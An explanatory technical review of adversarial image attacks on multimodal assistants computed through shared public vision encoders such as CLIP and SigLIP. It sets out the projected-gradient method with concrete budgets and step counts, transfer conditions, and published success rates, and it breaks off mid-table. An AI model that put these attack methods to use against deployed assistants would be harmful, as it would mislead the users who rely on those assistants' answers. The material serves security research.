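# Attacking multimodal language models through shared open vision encoders

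## How assistants read images, and how an altered image misleads them

A vision-language assistant can answer questions about pictures that a person uploads. It combines a language model with a second network, called a vision encoder, which converts each picture into lists of numbers called vectors. The language model processes these vectors alongside the words of the question. Training a good vision encoder takes a lot of computing, so many developers build their assistants around one of the several encoders that other organisations have published for anyone to download. The best known is CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021. The name also covers open encoders that other groups have since trained in the same way.

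The practice creates a security risk. A small, deliberately computed change to an image can make a neural network misread it without a person noticing anything odd. Computing such a change normally requires access to the network's weights. When an assistant contains a public encoder, an attacker has the weights of that part even if the rest is hidden, and can prepare a misleading image using the encoder alone. However, encoders that different groups trained separately also have weaknesses in common, so an attack on an assistant may succeed because of the shared encoder, these common weaknesses, or both. Telling these causes apart requires knowing what happens to an image between upload and answer.

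### From pixels to an answer

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, write the typical assistant as three functions applied in sequence:

$$y = L(M(f(I)), T)$$

Here *I* is the image, *T* the text of the question, *f* the vision encoder, *M* the projector (a small trained module that converts the encoder's vectors into inputs for the language model), *L* the language model and *y* the answer. Before the image reaches the encoder, ordinary software prepares it, usually by resizing it.

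*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an open research assistant whose simple parts make it a convenient example. The software first resizes the picture to 336 × 336 pixels. The encoder divides it into squares of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in all. It turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers in which every patch can draw on information from every other. The encoder outputs 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and the projector maps them to 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers, the width of a word vector in the language model (*X-LLaVA*, 2024). The language model then processes these vectors as if they were words placed before the question, and generates its answer. It never receives the pixels, so if the encoder's vectors describe the wrong thing, it cannot check them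 against the picture.

Projectors vary in how much they do. The first LLaVA, presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), used a single matrix, which LLaVA-1.5 replaced a few months later with a two-layer network. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger projector, the 188-million-parameter Q-Former. Its 32 learned query vectors pick out information from the encoder's output, reducing, for example, a grid of 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers to 32 vectors of 768. The paper describes the Q-Former as an information bottleneck that keeps what is useful for producing text and drops the rest.

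Preprocessing varies too. The release notes for LLaVA-1.6, also known as LLaVA-NeXT (LLaVA, 2024), describe splitting pictures of up to 672 × 672 pixels into a grid of tiles. *Qwen2-VL* (2024), from the Chinese company Alibaba, dropped the fixed size, so the number of vectors depends on the size of the picture. A 224 × 224 image contains 256 patches, which the model merges four at a time into 64 vectors and encloses between two markers, for a total of 66. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, and tiling moves the patch boundaries. Both happen before the encoder gets the image and can weaken the effect of a change that an attacker computed for a different size.

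### How CLIP learns from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for pairs whose text included one of 500,000 query terms, and took at most 20,000 pairs per term. The text that already accompanied each image served as its label, so nobody had to label the images by hand.

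CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, and the training task is matching. At each step the software takes a batch of *N* image-caption pairs and encodes all the images and all the captions. It then compares every image with every caption by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Writing $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image *i* and caption *j*, the model's probability that the two belong together is

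$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

The first term of the training loss is the average of $-\log p_{ii}$ over the batch, which penalizes the model for giving the true caption a low probability. The second term does the same for matching each caption to its image, and the final loss is the mean of the two. The temperature τ controls how sharply the model separates close candidates. It starts at 0.07 and is learned during training. At 0.07, a caption whose similarity to the image is 0.1 higher than a rival's is about four times as probable. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step involved more than a billion possible pairings, of which 32,768 were correct.

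To match pictures with their captions, the image encoder has to put into its vectors whatever captions tend to mention, which also makes it useful for other purposes. Given only the category names, CLIP classified 76.2% of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard benchmark, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training pictures. Radford and colleagues published the weights.

CLIP is trained by comparing a single summary vector per image with a single vector per caption. Assistants built on it mostly discard the summary vector and use the vectors for individual patches, sometimes from an earlier layer. Li and colleagues, for example, removed the encoder's last layer because the one before it gave slightly better results. An attacker who disturbs only the summary vector may therefore be changing something the language model never receives.

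The main reason to reuse such an encoder is to save money. The largest of CLIP's transformer-based image encoders took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors. LLaVA-1.5, which starts from that encoder, took about 26 hours on eight newer, faster processors. *MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trained only a single projection layer, which took about ten hours on four processors. The BLIP-2 team also keeps the reused parts "frozen", meaning that training does not alter their weights, because further training can make a network forget what it has learned. Freezing need not reduce quality. *SigLIP 2* (2025), which introduced a newer encoder family from Google, kept the encoder frozen in its own assistant tests on the grounds that this had essentially no effect on the results.

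### Which assistants use which encoder

| Assistant | Vision encoder | Relation to a public encoder |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (2023) | EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14, or CLIP ViT-L/14 | Same weights, frozen |
| MiniGPT-4 (2023) | EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14, taken from BLIP-2 | Same weights, frozen |
| InstructBLIP (2023) | EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14, taken from BLIP-2 | Same weights, frozen |
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | Same weights, frozen |
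| LLaVA-1.6 (2024) | CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | Public weights, trained further |
| Qwen2.5-VL (2025) | Alibaba's own redesigned encoder | Built in-house, from scratch |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | SigLIP-style encoder at 896 pixels | Same type of architecture as SigLIP |
| InternVL3.5 (2025) | InternViT | Built in-house |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 (2025) | RICE-ViT | Built in-house |
| Qwen3-VL (2025) | SigLIP 2 | Public weights, trained further |

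In the encoder names, "ViT" stands for vision transformer, the letter after it gives the encoder's size, and 14 is the width of a patch in pixels. EVA-CLIP is a CLIP-type encoder from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. SigLIP is Google's variant of CLIP, trained by scoring each image-caption pair on its own instead of against the whole batch.

Several assistants from 2023 share a vision encoder. *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) attached the same frozen encoder to four different language models and trained only the Q-Former between them. MiniGPT-4 also used that encoder, with BLIP-2's Q-Former. Downloading this one encoder therefore gave an attacker the exact visual front end of three families of assistants, and downloading OpenAI's CLIP gave them LLaVA's. *Typography Leads Semantic Diversifying* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the assistants of the time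 and found that they mainly used two types of encoder architecture, in various sizes.

Freezing the encoder was the first practice to become less common. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) compares the two LLaVA recipes. In the main stage of training, LLaVA-1.5 updates the projector and the language model, while LLaVA-1.6 also updates the encoder. The encoder may have changed only modestly, since a later post by the same project, LLaVA (2024), lists a learning rate for the encoder that is one tenth of the language model's. Each training step therefore moved the encoder's weights comparatively little, but the learning rate alone doesn't show how far they ended up from the public version. Both recipes are still standard in research. *OpenVision* (2025), which presents a fully open family of encoders, tests its encoders in a frozen setup and in one where everything is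 trainable.

SigLIP then began to replace CLIP. *VideoLLaMA 3* (2025) compared CLIP, SigLIP and a third public encoder, DFN, all frozen and each at its native resolution, and chose SigLIP, whose advantage was clearest on tasks that involve reading text. As of October 2026, variants of its successor, SigLIP 2, held the first nine places in the ranking from *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which tests off-the-shelf encoders inside assistants.

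Alibaba's Qwen series moved from a borrowed encoder to its own, then back to a borrowed one. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), its developers trained a redesigned encoder from scratch, beginning with a CLIP-style matching phase. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) recounts how they replaced it with SigLIP 2 in the next version, Qwen3-VL. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says that the team started from Google's official weights and trained the encoder much further. They first adapted it to images of varying size, then froze it while aligning the projector, and then trained all parts together on roughly 2.1 trillion tokens (units of text or image). Qwen3-VL also takes vectors from three intermediate levels of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model. It reuses the public encoder more loosely than LLaVA-1.5 does, since the victim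 model contains a further-trained version of that encoder and not a copy.

Other developers use their own encoders. According to *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), InternVL3.5 uses InternViT, the InternVL project's own encoder, and Google's Gemma 3 uses a SigLIP-type encoder. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) departed from earlier LLaVA models by using RICE-ViT, an encoder from its own team. These projects publish the weights of the finished assistant, including the encoder, so an attacker can still download the exact encoder. In-house training does change how many other assistants an attacker can target with the same encoder.

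Most commercial developers do not disclose which encoder their assistants use or whether it began as a public one, so claims that a commercial system shares an encoder with an open one are guesses. Zhu and colleagues noted in 2023 that GPT-4's technical details were undisclosed, and Cheng and colleagues treat commercial assistants as fully closed.

### What counts as an attack, and as a success

An adversarial perturbation is a small, computed change to an image's pixels that makes a model misread the image. Researchers limit its size with a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any colour value. Each pixel has three colour values, for red, green and blue, and each is a whole number from 0 to 255. Papers write the budget as a fraction because software usually divides these values by 255 before computing. A common budget is 8/255, about 3% of the full range.

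If a brownish-orange pixel has red 200, green 120 and blue 40, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can set red anywhere from 192 to 208, green from 112 to 128 and blue from 32 to 48. That leaves 17 options for each colour and 4,913 for the pixel, all hard to tell from the original by eye. The limit applies separately to each of the 338,688 colour values in a 336 × 336 image, so the attacker can change every one by the full amount. Some studies allow 16/255, which doubles the permitted shift and makes the alteration easier to notice. A result obtained with one budget is weak evidence about the other.

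The surrogate is the open model on which the attacker computes the perturbation, and the victim is the model on which the attacker tests the finished image. Transfer means success on a victim that the attacker did not use in the computation. Zhang and colleagues point out that an image prepared on an encoder must disturb the victim's encoder, and that the disturbance must then survive the projector and the language model and change the answer. They work in a black-box setting, where the attacker knows nothing about the victim's internals, and their attacker also sends it no trial queries. In a white-box setting, the attacker knows everything about the victim's internals. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Break the Visual Perception*, call the setting grey-box when the attacker has the encoder's weights but not the rest of the model.

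An untargeted attack only has to make the answer wrong. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce a meaning or text that the attacker chose in advance, and only a few of the many wrong descriptions of a photograph match a given one. The attack success rate is the share of test images on which an attack meets the study's own criterion. Wang and colleagues count a success whenever the assistant's description does not fit the facts, while Cheng and colleagues count one only if a chosen word, such as "unknown", appears in the reply. In an example from Wang and colleagues, LLaVA described a picture of a dog lying on the ground as a person holding a phone, which meets their criterion but would not meet the one Cheng and colleagues use. Percentages from the two kinds of study are therefore not directly comparable.

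### How the attacker computes the image

The usual method is projected gradient descent, which improves the perturbation in many small steps. The attacker first writes down a number to increase, the loss. In an untargeted attack on an encoder, this can be the distance between the vectors for the altered image and the vectors for the original. For a targeted attack, the attacker can instead use closeness to the vectors of some other picture or caption. The rest is a loop:

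$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_t))\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after *t* steps, α the step size, ε the budget and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. The gradient, $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$, gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each colour value is raised slightly. The attacker uses only the sign and moves each value by α in the direction that increases the loss. "Clip" then brings any value that differs from the original by more than ε back within that limit. This step is the "projection". A further check keeps all values within the range an image can store. The method is called "descent" by convention, although this form of it increases the loss.

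Wang and colleagues use a budget of 8/255, a step of 1/255 and 1,000 steps. With these settings, the red value of 200 would go to 201 after one upward step and could reach 208 after eight. A ninth would take it to 209, and the clipping would return it to 208. Most of the 1,000 steps therefore go into revising which values should be at the top of their range and which at the bottom. The procedure starts from a little random noise because, if the loss is the squared distance from the original's vectors, its gradient at the unaltered image is zero and the loop would never change the image.

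Changes this small can mislead a model because their effects on the loss roughly add up across all the colour values. Random noise moves some values in a direction that helps the attack and others in a direction that hinders it, so most of the effect cancels. Following the gradient moves every value in a helpful direction. If every value had equal influence, aligned changes across the 338,688 values would have about 580 times the effect of random changes of the same size, because a random sum grows only with the square root of the number of terms. Real networks are not that simple, but when Wang and colleagues added small random noise, it did have little effect, moving the score for how well LLaVA's captions fitted the pictures only from 31.94 to 31.65.

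Finding the gradient means working backwards through the network's calculations, which requires its weights. A public encoder's weights are available to anyone. Attacking the encoder alone also takes less computation, because it skips the language model, which makes up nearly all of the network. In the smallest version of LLaVA-1.6, the encoder accounts for 303.5 million of 7.06 billion parameters, or about 4%. Cheng and colleagues, who ran the computation through entire assistants, needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor for 300 images.

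## What encoder reuse means and how to measure its share

An attacker who computes an image on a public encoder learns most when the victim contains that same encoder. Suppose the attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image *I*, using a surrogate encoder $f^S$, and the victim's encoder is $f^V$. If the two have identical weights, and the same software prepares the image for both, then

$$f^V(I+\delta) = f^S(I+\delta)$$

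for every image and every perturbation. By running the public encoder, the attacker obtains exactly the vectors that the victim's projector will receive. For LLaVA-1.5 that means all 589,824 numbers. In the formula $L(M(f(I)), T)$, only the projector *M* and the language model *L* remain unknown, along with whatever question *T* the user will ask.

The equation depends on the preprocessing as well as the weights, so it no longer holds if the victim model resizes the image differently or cuts it into tiles.

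### Why a shared encoder can be enough

Wang, Yao and colleagues made this argument in a 2018 study, *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, of image classifiers whose developers had copied the early layers of a public network, frozen them, and trained only the layers after them. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output. If an altered picture of a cat produces exactly the same values at the last frozen layer as a picture of a dog, the classifier must give both pictures the same label, whatever the weights in its later layers.

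Likewise, if $f(I+\delta) = f(J)$ for some other picture *J*, the assistant responds to the altered image exactly as it would to *J*. This holds for any projector, language model and question, so the attacker doesn't need to know any of them.

In practice a small perturbation cannot produce an exact match, so the attacker gets as close as the limit on its size allows. This was often close enough in the 2018 experiments. Wang and colleagues attacked a face recogniser that kept 15 of its 16 layers frozen, and made it name a chosen other person in 92.6% of attempts. The success rate fell to 1.2% or less when they matched the values at layer 10 or earlier, because those layers represent lines and edges, which are hard to imitate with a small perturbation. They also tried a conventional attack on the public network's own final classification, but fewer than 0.3% of those images fooled the derived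 classifiers, which had a new final layer.

An attack on an assistant therefore has to reproduce whatever the language model receives from the encoder. For most assistants, that is the set of patch vectors. Qwen3-VL's language model also receives vectors from three intermediate levels, so matching only the final layer would not be enough, even if the weights were identical.

### The two conditions for transfer

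Zhang and colleagues define transfer from a surrogate *S* to a victim *V* for one image, one question and one correct answer *y*:

$$\mathcal{T}(S \to V; I, T, y) = \mathbb{1}\big[L^V(M^V(f^V(I+\delta)), T) \neq y\big]$$

The expression equals 1 if the victim's answer differs from *y* and 0 otherwise. Averaging it over the test images gives an attack success rate. An image can have many correct captions, and a strict comparison would count every rewording as a success, so the study has another model judge whether the caption fits the image.

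For an attack to transfer, a perturbation computed on $f^S$ must also alter the output of $f^V$, which Zhang and colleagues call cross-encoder transferability. The altered vectors must then change the model's answer, which they call encoder-to-model transferability.

If the preprocessing matches and the attack worked on the surrogate, which the attacker can check in advance, encoder reuse guarantees the first condition but not the second. A projector can discard part of the change. BLIP-2's Q-Former, for example, outputs less than a tenth as many numbers as it receives, so many different encoder outputs must give nearly the same input to the language model. The question matters too, since an attack that makes a dog look like a cat need not change the answer to "Is it daytime?" According to Zhang and colleagues, the patches most important for LLaVA's answer and those most important to CLIP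 have an overlap of 0.11, about the same as two random selections of a fifth of the patches each.

The gap between the two conditions can be large. The same study lists both OpenFlamingo and LLaVA as using CLIP ViT-L/14, but one of its attacks succeeds on 99.8% of OpenFlamingo's captions and 46.0% of LLaVA's. Some of this difference may come from the first condition, because CLIP ViT-L/14 exists in versions for different image sizes.

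Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, give a mathematical reason why a change to internal vectors can lose its effect in another model. They consider two networks that compute the same function. The first turns an input *x* into internal vectors $\phi(x)$ and outputs $w \cdot \phi(x)$. The second holds the same vectors in rotated form, $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, and its final weights undo the rotation. Any change to the input has the same effect on both. If the attacker instead adds a change *d* directly to the internal vectors, the output moves by $w \cdot d$ in the first network and by $w \cdot Qd$ in the second. For a random rotation and the strongest possible *d*, the second effect is equally likely to help or hinder the attacker. Its average size relative to the first is about

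$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

where *H* is the length of the vectors. At 5,120, the length of the vectors that LLaVA-1.5's projector produces, this comes to about 1%.

Real models differ by more than a random rotation, as the paper acknowledges. But when Gupta and colleagues compared assistants, no pair had similar image vectors after the projector. An attack that exploits a peculiarity of one assistant's projected vectors is therefore unlikely to work on another, even if both contain the same encoder. An attack that moves the encoder's output close to that of another real picture avoids this problem, because each projector has learned to handle such vectors in its own way. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised images through whole assistants. They found that a shared vision encoder was not enough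 for transfer and that only nearly identical models showed some. The differences between assistants' projected vectors may explain this result.

### Degrees of sharing

"The same encoder" can mean several things, and the first condition becomes less certain as two encoders have less in common.

| What the two encoders share | Example | How to classify a successful transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | CLIP and the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Encoder reuse |
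| The same weights, trained further in the victim | SigLIP 2 and the encoder in Qwen3-VL | Encoder reuse |
| Architecture and training recipe, but separate training | OpenAI's CLIP and another group's CLIP of the same size | General transferability |
| Similar training data only | CLIP and an encoder of another design, also trained on captioned web images | General transferability |
| Nothing known | CLIP and the encoder in a commercial assistant | Unknown |

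In *Renofeation*, Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020) measured how further training of a public network affects attacks on image classifiers built from it. They built classifiers for five tasks, such as recognising dog breeds or flowers, and attacked them with the method of *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, which needs only the public network. The attack succeeded on 86% to 96% of images when the public layers were frozen. When training could also change those layers, success ranged from 14% on flowers to 89% on dogs. Against networks of the same architecture trained from scratch on each task, it was only 3% to 7%.

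Success rates in the wide middle range varied with how far training had moved the classifier from the public network. Across tasks and training methods, Chin and colleagues found that the attack worked less often as this distance grew. Some training methods penalise a network for moving away from its starting point. In flower classification, the attack's success rate rose from 14% with ordinary training to 17% with a penalty on changes to the weights, and to 44% with a penalty on changes to the internal features.

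Other evidence suggests that "trained further" covers very different cases. In the 2018 study, Wang and colleagues achieved only 1.1% targeted success against a flower classifier after every layer had been retrained. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023), however, reports that its attack remained highly effective after full retraining. Gupta and colleagues trained one language model further on three datasets, for up to 800 steps. The internal vectors of all 13 resulting versions stayed closely aligned, and attacks on those vectors carried over between versions. Qwen3-VL's encoder went through far more training than that, so we can't assume it still behaves like the public SigLIP 2.

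Separate training doesn't always protect a model either. Gupta and colleagues trained ten classifiers that differed only in their random starting point, and pixel changes computed on some of them worked almost as well on the others. Two differences between the experiments probably explain the gap between this result and the 3% to 7% from *Renofeation*. First, the ten classifiers were trained on the same pictures, while the networks trained from scratch in *Renofeation* never saw the public network's data. Second, Gupta and colleagues targeted a category that all ten networks recognised, while the *Renofeation* attack increases the activation of one particular unit inside the public network, and the unit in the same position of a separately trained network need not represent the same thing.

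What two encoders share is separate from what the attacker knows. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) distinguishes attackers who have both the encoder and its training data, those who have only the encoder, and those who have neither. An attacker who tries CLIP against a commercial assistant without knowing its design gets the full benefit of reuse if the assistant uses CLIP. Attackers can sometimes find out which network a model is built on. When only a classifier's last layer had been retrained, Wang and colleagues could identify the underlying public network from the classifier's responses to a few specially prepared images. The method failed when more layers had been retrained.

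### What each explanation predicts

Swapping one component at a time can show whether reuse or general transferability accounts for an attack's success.

| What changes | Prediction if reuse explains the success | Prediction if general transferability explains it |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's language model | Success continues, as far as the new model responds to the altered vectors | The same |
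| The victim's encoder | Success falls towards the error rate without an attack | Success stays at a similar level |
| The attacker's surrogate | The victim's own encoder is by far the best surrogate | Other encoders of similar quality work about as well |

Separating the two explanations requires changing the encoder, because both predict that the attack will still work when only the language model changes. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that transfer depends largely on the encoder and that a shared language model adds little, as reuse predicts. Changing the language model tests the second condition. If success drops while the encoder and preprocessing stay the same, the cause must lie in the projector or the language model.

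However, the encoder is rarely the only thing that changes in a swap, because a new encoder usually needs a new projector and developers often retrain the language model as well. The new encoder may also be harder to fool, which would lower the attack success rate for reasons unrelated to reuse. To rule this out, a researcher can compute attacks on each encoder and test both sets on both assistants. If each assistant is much more vulnerable to attacks computed on its own encoder, and by about the same margin, differences in robustness cannot explain the result.

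Transfer needs to be measured in both directions because it is often lopsided. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) tested three sizes of CLIP and found that perturbations from ViT-B/32 transferred to the other two better than those from ViT-L/14 did. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) likewise found that success varied substantially between pairs of models and differed by direction.

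### The reuse share

Most studies find neither a complete collapse nor no change at all, so it helps to express the drop as a number. Let *A* be the attack success rate on victims that contain the surrogate's encoder, *B* the rate on victims with a different encoder, and *C* the rate at which victims answer wrongly without an attack. The reuse share is

$$R = \frac{A - B}{A - C}$$

The denominator is the success that the attack adds beyond ordinary errors, and the numerator is the part of that added success that disappears when the encoder is different. *R* is 100% if the attack achieves nothing on other encoders, zero if it works equally well on them, and negative if it works better on them. The reuse share is a rough yardstick for comparing studies designed for other purposes, not an established metric.

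Suppose that an attack succeeds on 80% of images when the encoder is the same and on 50% when it is different, and that the assistants get 5% wrong even without an attack. The attack adds 75 percentage points when the encoder is the same, and 30 of those disappear when it is different, so the reuse share is 30/75, or 40%. The other 60% would be general transferability. The fraction of successful images that worked because of reuse may differ from 40%, because some images may fool only the assistants with a different encoder, and comparing averages doesn't reveal them.

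Subtracting *C* matters because ordinary errors can be common. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, LLaVA got 51.2% of questions about text in images wrong without any attack. Error rates also differ between assistants. If the different-encoder victims in the example made 20% errors on their own instead of 5%, the attack would add only 30 points there, and the reuse share would be 60%. In such cases each group needs its own baseline:

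$$R = 1 - \frac{B - C_B}{A - C_A}$$

Chin and colleagues avoid the problem by counting only images that the classifier got right before the attack, which makes *C* zero. If *A* is their frozen classifiers and *B* is those trained from scratch, the reuse share is between 92% and 97% on all five tasks. The share is probably much lower for assistants, because their encoders have usually all been trained on large collections of web images and so have more in common.

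### Why the figure changes with the test

The same pair of assistants can produce very different reuse shares. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Hypothetical test | A | B | C | Reuse share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 80 | 50 | 5 | 40% |
| Larger perturbation budget | 98 | 85 | 5 | 14% |
| Attack designed to transfer | 85 | 65 | 5 | 25% |
| Targeted attack | 40 | 4 | 0 | 90% |
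| Very weak attack | 9 | 7 | 5 | 50% |

With a larger budget, success on the same-encoder victims soon approaches 100%, while success on the others continues to climb. The reuse share then falls even if the shared encoder still gives the attacker a large advantage, because the success rate doesn't measure how far past the threshold an attack went. With a very weak attack, *A* is barely above *C*, so small errors change the share a lot. If *B* in the last row were 6 or 8 instead of 7, the share would be 75% or 25%.

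Greater attack strength can move the figure in either direction. An attacker who optimises over several encoders at once, or over randomly resized copies of the image, aims to raise *B*. Optimising harder on a single encoder may raise only *A*. In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (2026) altered pictures so that CLIP would match them to a chosen text, then measured whether a separately trained classifier's evidence score for the chosen object also rose. At a very large budget of 64/255, replacing their 20-step attack with a standard 100-step one raised CLIP's similarity score from 0.49 to 0.63. The classifier's evidence score fell slightly, from 0.75 to 0.61, on a scale where an equal blend with a real picture of the object scores about 5.4. A high score on the attacked encoder is therefore poor evidence that the attack will work on other encoders.

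Targeted attacks should usually give a higher reuse share than untargeted ones, because few wrong answers count as a success and the attack therefore depends more on precise knowledge of the victim's vectors. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025), which re-ran an earlier attack on assistants, found that targeted transfer was notably higher between models with similar encoders, such as BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, and highly variable otherwise. The paper therefore used untargeted success to compare models.

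Sampling error also makes the share uncertain. With 100 test images in each group, the 40% in the first row could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 55%, even if *C* were known exactly. A reuse share is most informative when *A* and *B* come from the same study, with the same attack, budget and success criterion, and when neither is close to 100% or to *C*.

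## Attacks computed on the encoder alone and tested on assistants that contain it

To calculate a reuse share, researchers need to test the same attack on assistants that contain the attacked encoder and on assistants that don't. Most of the early work tests only assistants that contain it. That work was designed to test whether an attacker who has the encoder, but not the assistant's language model, can make the assistant answer wrongly at all.

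### Steering an image towards a chosen meaning

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, used public models such as CLIP to compute altered images and tested them on six open models, including LLaVA, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. The attack was targeted, meaning that they picked a random, unrelated caption for each photograph and tried to make the tested model describe the photograph that way. They changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range.

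Because CLIP's training gives a picture and its caption similar vectors, the attacker can move the photograph's summary vector $c(I+\delta)$ towards the vector $g(t)$ of a chosen caption *t*, or towards the summary vector $c(J)$ of some other picture *J*:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \cos\big(c(I+\delta),\, g(t)\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \cos\big(c(I+\delta),\, c(J)\big)$$

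For the second version, Zhao and colleagues made *J* from the caption with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text.

Matching the generated picture worked better on the victims than matching the caption directly, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to overfitting in the caption-matching attack. Caption matching did better on the surrogate, CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder, where it raised the similarity between photograph and caption from 0.14 to 0.57, while picture matching raised it only to 0.30. The generated pictures themselves score 0.31, so an image that scores 0.57 fits the caption far better than a real picture of the subject would, probably because it exploits quirks of one encoder. The picture-matching attack scores about the same as a real picture would, so it probably depends less on such quirks.

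The table gives the average similarity in meaning between each victim's answer and the target caption:

| Victim | Unaltered image | Picture-matching attack | The same, plus trial queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 |

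A successful attack could persist through a conversation. MiniGPT-4 mistook a picture of a monkey with a lightsaber for an astronaut riding a horse, and answered a follow-up question accordingly. But transfer alone hardly affected LLaVA. Nearly all of the effect came from a second stage, in which the attacker sends the victim model 100 slightly varied images per step and uses its answers to estimate which changes help. This stage doesn't depend on knowing the victim model's encoder.

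We can't learn much about reuse from this experiment, because the paper names CLIP and BLIP as surrogates but doesn't specify which one produced the images for each victim. BLIP's large rise may come from images computed on BLIP itself. LLaVA's tiny rise may come from using a surrogate other than its own encoder, or from attacking the summary vector, which LLaVA discards.

### Moving an image away from its true caption

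*On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues, 2023) matches the surrogate encoder to the assistant being attacked, using CLIP for LLaVA-1.5 and EVA-CLIP for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. Its untargeted attack changes the picture so that its summary vector fits other texts better than the correct one, such as "a photo of a sheep".

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after a standard 20-step attack at 8/255. In the first test, the assistant describes the picture, and the researchers check whether the closest human-written caption in the collection belongs to that picture.

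| Test | LLaVA-1.5 | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description leads to the right caption | 36.6 → 13.1 | 32.3 → 1.4 | 37.8 → 1.9 |
| Naming the main object | 87.5 → 48.3 | 86.5 → 28.6 | 89.9 → 21.1 |
| Naming it, with a description of the object in the prompt | 93.7 → 73.6 | 97.7 → 87.5 | 88.9 → 66.9 |
| General questions (VQAv2) | 78.4 → 64.4 | 66.9 → 50.6 | 76.1 → 56.3 |
| Science questions (ScienceQA) | 71.6 → 68.8 | 74.7 → 69.7 | 45.1 → 40.7 |

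LLaVA's performance fell less than that of the other two in every test except the one with a description in the prompt, where BLIP-2's fell least. This doesn't show that LLaVA is a more robust assistant, because the attack also did less damage to its encoder. The accuracy of CLIP, which LLaVA uses, at naming objects fell from 89% to 31%, while that of EVA-CLIP, which the other two use, fell from 94% to 19%.

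The damage depended heavily on the question. After an attack on the main object in one photograph, LLaVA got the colour of the plane wrong but still answered correctly whether the picture was taken at sunset. Science questions often contain enough text to answer without the picture. A description in the prompt also helped. Under a much stronger attack, with a budget of 51/255, BLIP-2's accuracy with the description rose to 98.4%, above its score on unaltered pictures. Cui and colleagues suspect that it ignored the picture and repeated the object from the prompt.

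Another algorithm tested, CW (named after its inventors, Carlini and Wagner), looks for the smallest change that makes the encoder misclassify a picture. With CW in its strong setting, CLIP named the right object in only 0.04% of pictures, but LLaVA still named it in 77.1%, down from 87.5%. An attack can therefore make the encoder misclassify almost every picture and still leave most of the assistant's answers correct. CW only has to push the summary vector just past a classification boundary, and the vectors that LLaVA uses apparently still contained enough information to identify the object.

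### Disrupting every patch vector

VT-Attack, the method that Wang and colleagues present in *Break the Visual Perception*, acts on the vectors that the language model does receive. Its loss is the sum of three terms:

- The first grows as each patch vector moves away from its original value.
- The second concerns groups of patches. Patches that show the same object tend to have similar vectors, so a vector can change and still sit close to its old group. The researchers sort the original vectors into clusters and push each altered vector away from the centre of its old cluster.
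- The third lowers the match between the summary vector and the picture's caption, much as in the attack by Cui and colleagues.

They ran the attack at 8/255 on 1,000 photographs and asked each assistant for a one-sentence description. The scores below measure how well that description fits the original picture, so lower scores mean more damage. Otter, LLaMA-Adapter-v2, OpenFlamingo and mPLUG-Owl2 are other open research assistants.

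| Encoder attacked | Assistant | No attack | Attack through the whole assistant | Method of Cui and colleagues | VT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | LLaVA | 31.9 | 24.9 | 23.2 | 20.3 |
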